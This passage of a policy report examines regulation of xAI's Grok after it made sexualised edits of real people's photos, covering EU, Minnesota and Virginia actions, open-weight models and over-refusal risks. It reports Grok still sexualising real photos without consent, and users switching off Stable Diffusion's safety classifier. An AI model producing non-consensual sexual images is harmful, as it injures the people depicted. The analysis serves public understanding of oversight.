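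| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok | No new limits |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened its investigation of X | No new limits |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announced an investigation | X stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| Late January | The EU opened an investigation of X, and 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI | The number of sexualised images had fallen |
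| 1 August | Minnesota's ban took effect | Grok had changed in Minnesota by early September |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sued | Shortly before, Virginia's investigators could still get sexualised edits of real people |

X introduced the limit to paying users two days before Indonesia acted, although AP's account places it after the bans and describes it as a response to them. Regulators' questions and the bad press may still have prompted it. Virginia alleges that the limit raised X's revenue from purchases in its mobile app by 18% in a single day.

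The change of 14 January fits the claim that pressure worked much better. It came within four days of two national blocks and a British investigation. But Apple was also threatening to remove the app around then, and newspapers were covering the story heavily. We can't tell from the dates alone whether X was responding to fear of governments or fear of losing the App Store. Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks within weeks, after X offered further safeguards, so the blocks at least gave the two governments bargaining power.

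The places where the limits applied are better evidence of the law's effect. In January, xAI blocked the generation of images of people in revealing clothing, but only "where it's illegal". In September, Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the judge ruled. Bad publicity and Apple's threats would have affected Grok everywhere, so a change in one state with a new law very probably came from the law. The evidence would be stronger still if xAI loosened Grok there after the appeals court suspended the ban.

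Limits that follow the law so closely also leave people unprotected. A user in a country without a relevant law gets the looser product, and the person in the photograph may live in another country.

Pressure therefore seems to have led to fewer sexualised images without making Grok safe. The attorneys general who wrote in January accepted that xAI's measures "appear to have reduced" their number, but also asked it to let X users decide whether Grok could edit their pictures. Ten months later, Virginia's investigators found that Grok still sexualised ordinary photos of real people without asking about consent. These tests come from a plaintiff, but they are consistent with what Reuters and WIRED found earlier in the year.

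### Open weights and small foreign services

The EU ban applies to open-weight developers too, but after users get around a model's safeguards, a developer has to take only the corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributes the model. It also doesn't have to prevent misuse that requires "significant technical modification".

The first Stable Diffusion would probably fail this test because users could easily switch off its output classifier. FLUX.2 is more likely to pass because its developer trained it to resist such requests and had outsiders test it. Adapters are harder to judge because training one takes some skill, but downloading someone else's takes minutes. If downloading one counts as a significant modification, the ban poses little risk to open-weight developers. If it doesn't, many of them may be unable to comply.

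The ban can't take away copies that people already have. The AI Act also exempts purely personal use. A man who makes fake nudes of a colleague on his own computer may break criminal or privacy laws, but the authorities can't act until they learn about it.

Small undressing services are hard to regulate for a different reason. A large fine has little effect on a website with no office or assets in the EU. The EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission power over large platforms, including X, but Tech Policy Press points out that it doesn't cover standalone undressing apps. So on the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading.

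This is a sensible approach, because an app that people can't find or install has few users, and Apple's threat to xAI showed how much power a store has. It will work less well against websites that spread by word of mouth. National blocks have a similar weakness, because a determined user can get around them with a VPN, software that makes a connection appear to come from another country. They also cut off everyone who uses the service for harmless purposes.

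### When a broad rule blocks lawful pictures

xAI argues that Minnesota's law violates the constitutional right to free speech, calling it an "overbroad, content-based ban". TechSpot reports the company's claim that the law could cover shirtless men and harmless pictures of people in swimwear. xAI also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 banned images would owe $50 billion, or $500,000 for each image.

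The swimwear example seems inconsistent with Reuters' description of the law, which concerns intimate body parts that the original photo did not show. The argument about penalties is stronger. If a careful company made 10 million images a year for Minnesotans and its filters failed on one in 100,000, it would produce 100 banned images and, on xAI's reading, face up to $50 million in penalties. Its cheapest response would be to refuse anything that shows much skin, including medical drawings and classical nudes. If the law allows no defence based on the quality of a company's safeguards, it encourages over-refusal.

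Minnesota has a strong argument that such images cause harm, and Judge Frank noted that xAI didn't dispute the state's interest in curbing them. He rejected the company's request mainly because it hadn't shown urgent harm to itself, so his ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

The EU wrote its ban more narrowly. It exempts pictures that people have consented to, cartoons, nudes of people who don't exist or can't be identified, and medical uses. It also accepts reasonable safeguards instead of demanding perfect results. These limits protect careful companies and much of what artists and doctors need. But the ban also exempts partial nudity, so it doesn't cover the kind of picture that started the scandal.

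Frank's ruling and the appeals court's order both concern who should bear the risk while the case continues. In February 2026, the same appeals court had allowed Minnesota to keep enforcing another deepfake law, which targets videos meant to influence elections. xAI waited less than three months before asking for a suspension, whereas a state legislator who challenged the election law waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

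### What each company still decides

| Kind of picture | Legal minimum in December 2026 | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Making or sharing them is a crime in most countries. The EU also requires adequate safeguards in generators | Outside the EU, mostly how good its safeguards are |
| Intimate images of real adults without consent | Sharing them is a crime in the US and in England and Wales, where making them is too. The EU requires adequate safeguards | In most of the US, whether the generator can make them |
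| Real people in bikinis | Little. British law may cover some of them, and the EU ban mostly doesn't | Nearly everything |
| Realistic fakes of politicians | The EU requires marks and labels. Some American states punish people who spread election deepfakes | Whether to draw named politicians at all |
| Invented scenes of election fraud | The same marks and labels in the EU | Whether to refuse, draw a cartoon or make a photograph |
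| Violence, hate and forged documents | Users can break the law by using such pictures | Whether the generator draws them |

Legal minimums exist mostly where companies already agreed. OpenAI, Google and Midjourney had forbidden sexual images of real people for years, so the new laws require little change from them and affect xAI and the undressing apps most. In tests, rival generators differed most over named public figures, and neither American federal law nor the EU ban stops a company from depicting them fully clothed. Google and Meta were free to ignore OpenAI's cartoon rule during the 2026 midterms, and a European company that generates a convincing photograph of a stuffed ballot box complies with the AI Act as long as it marks the file.
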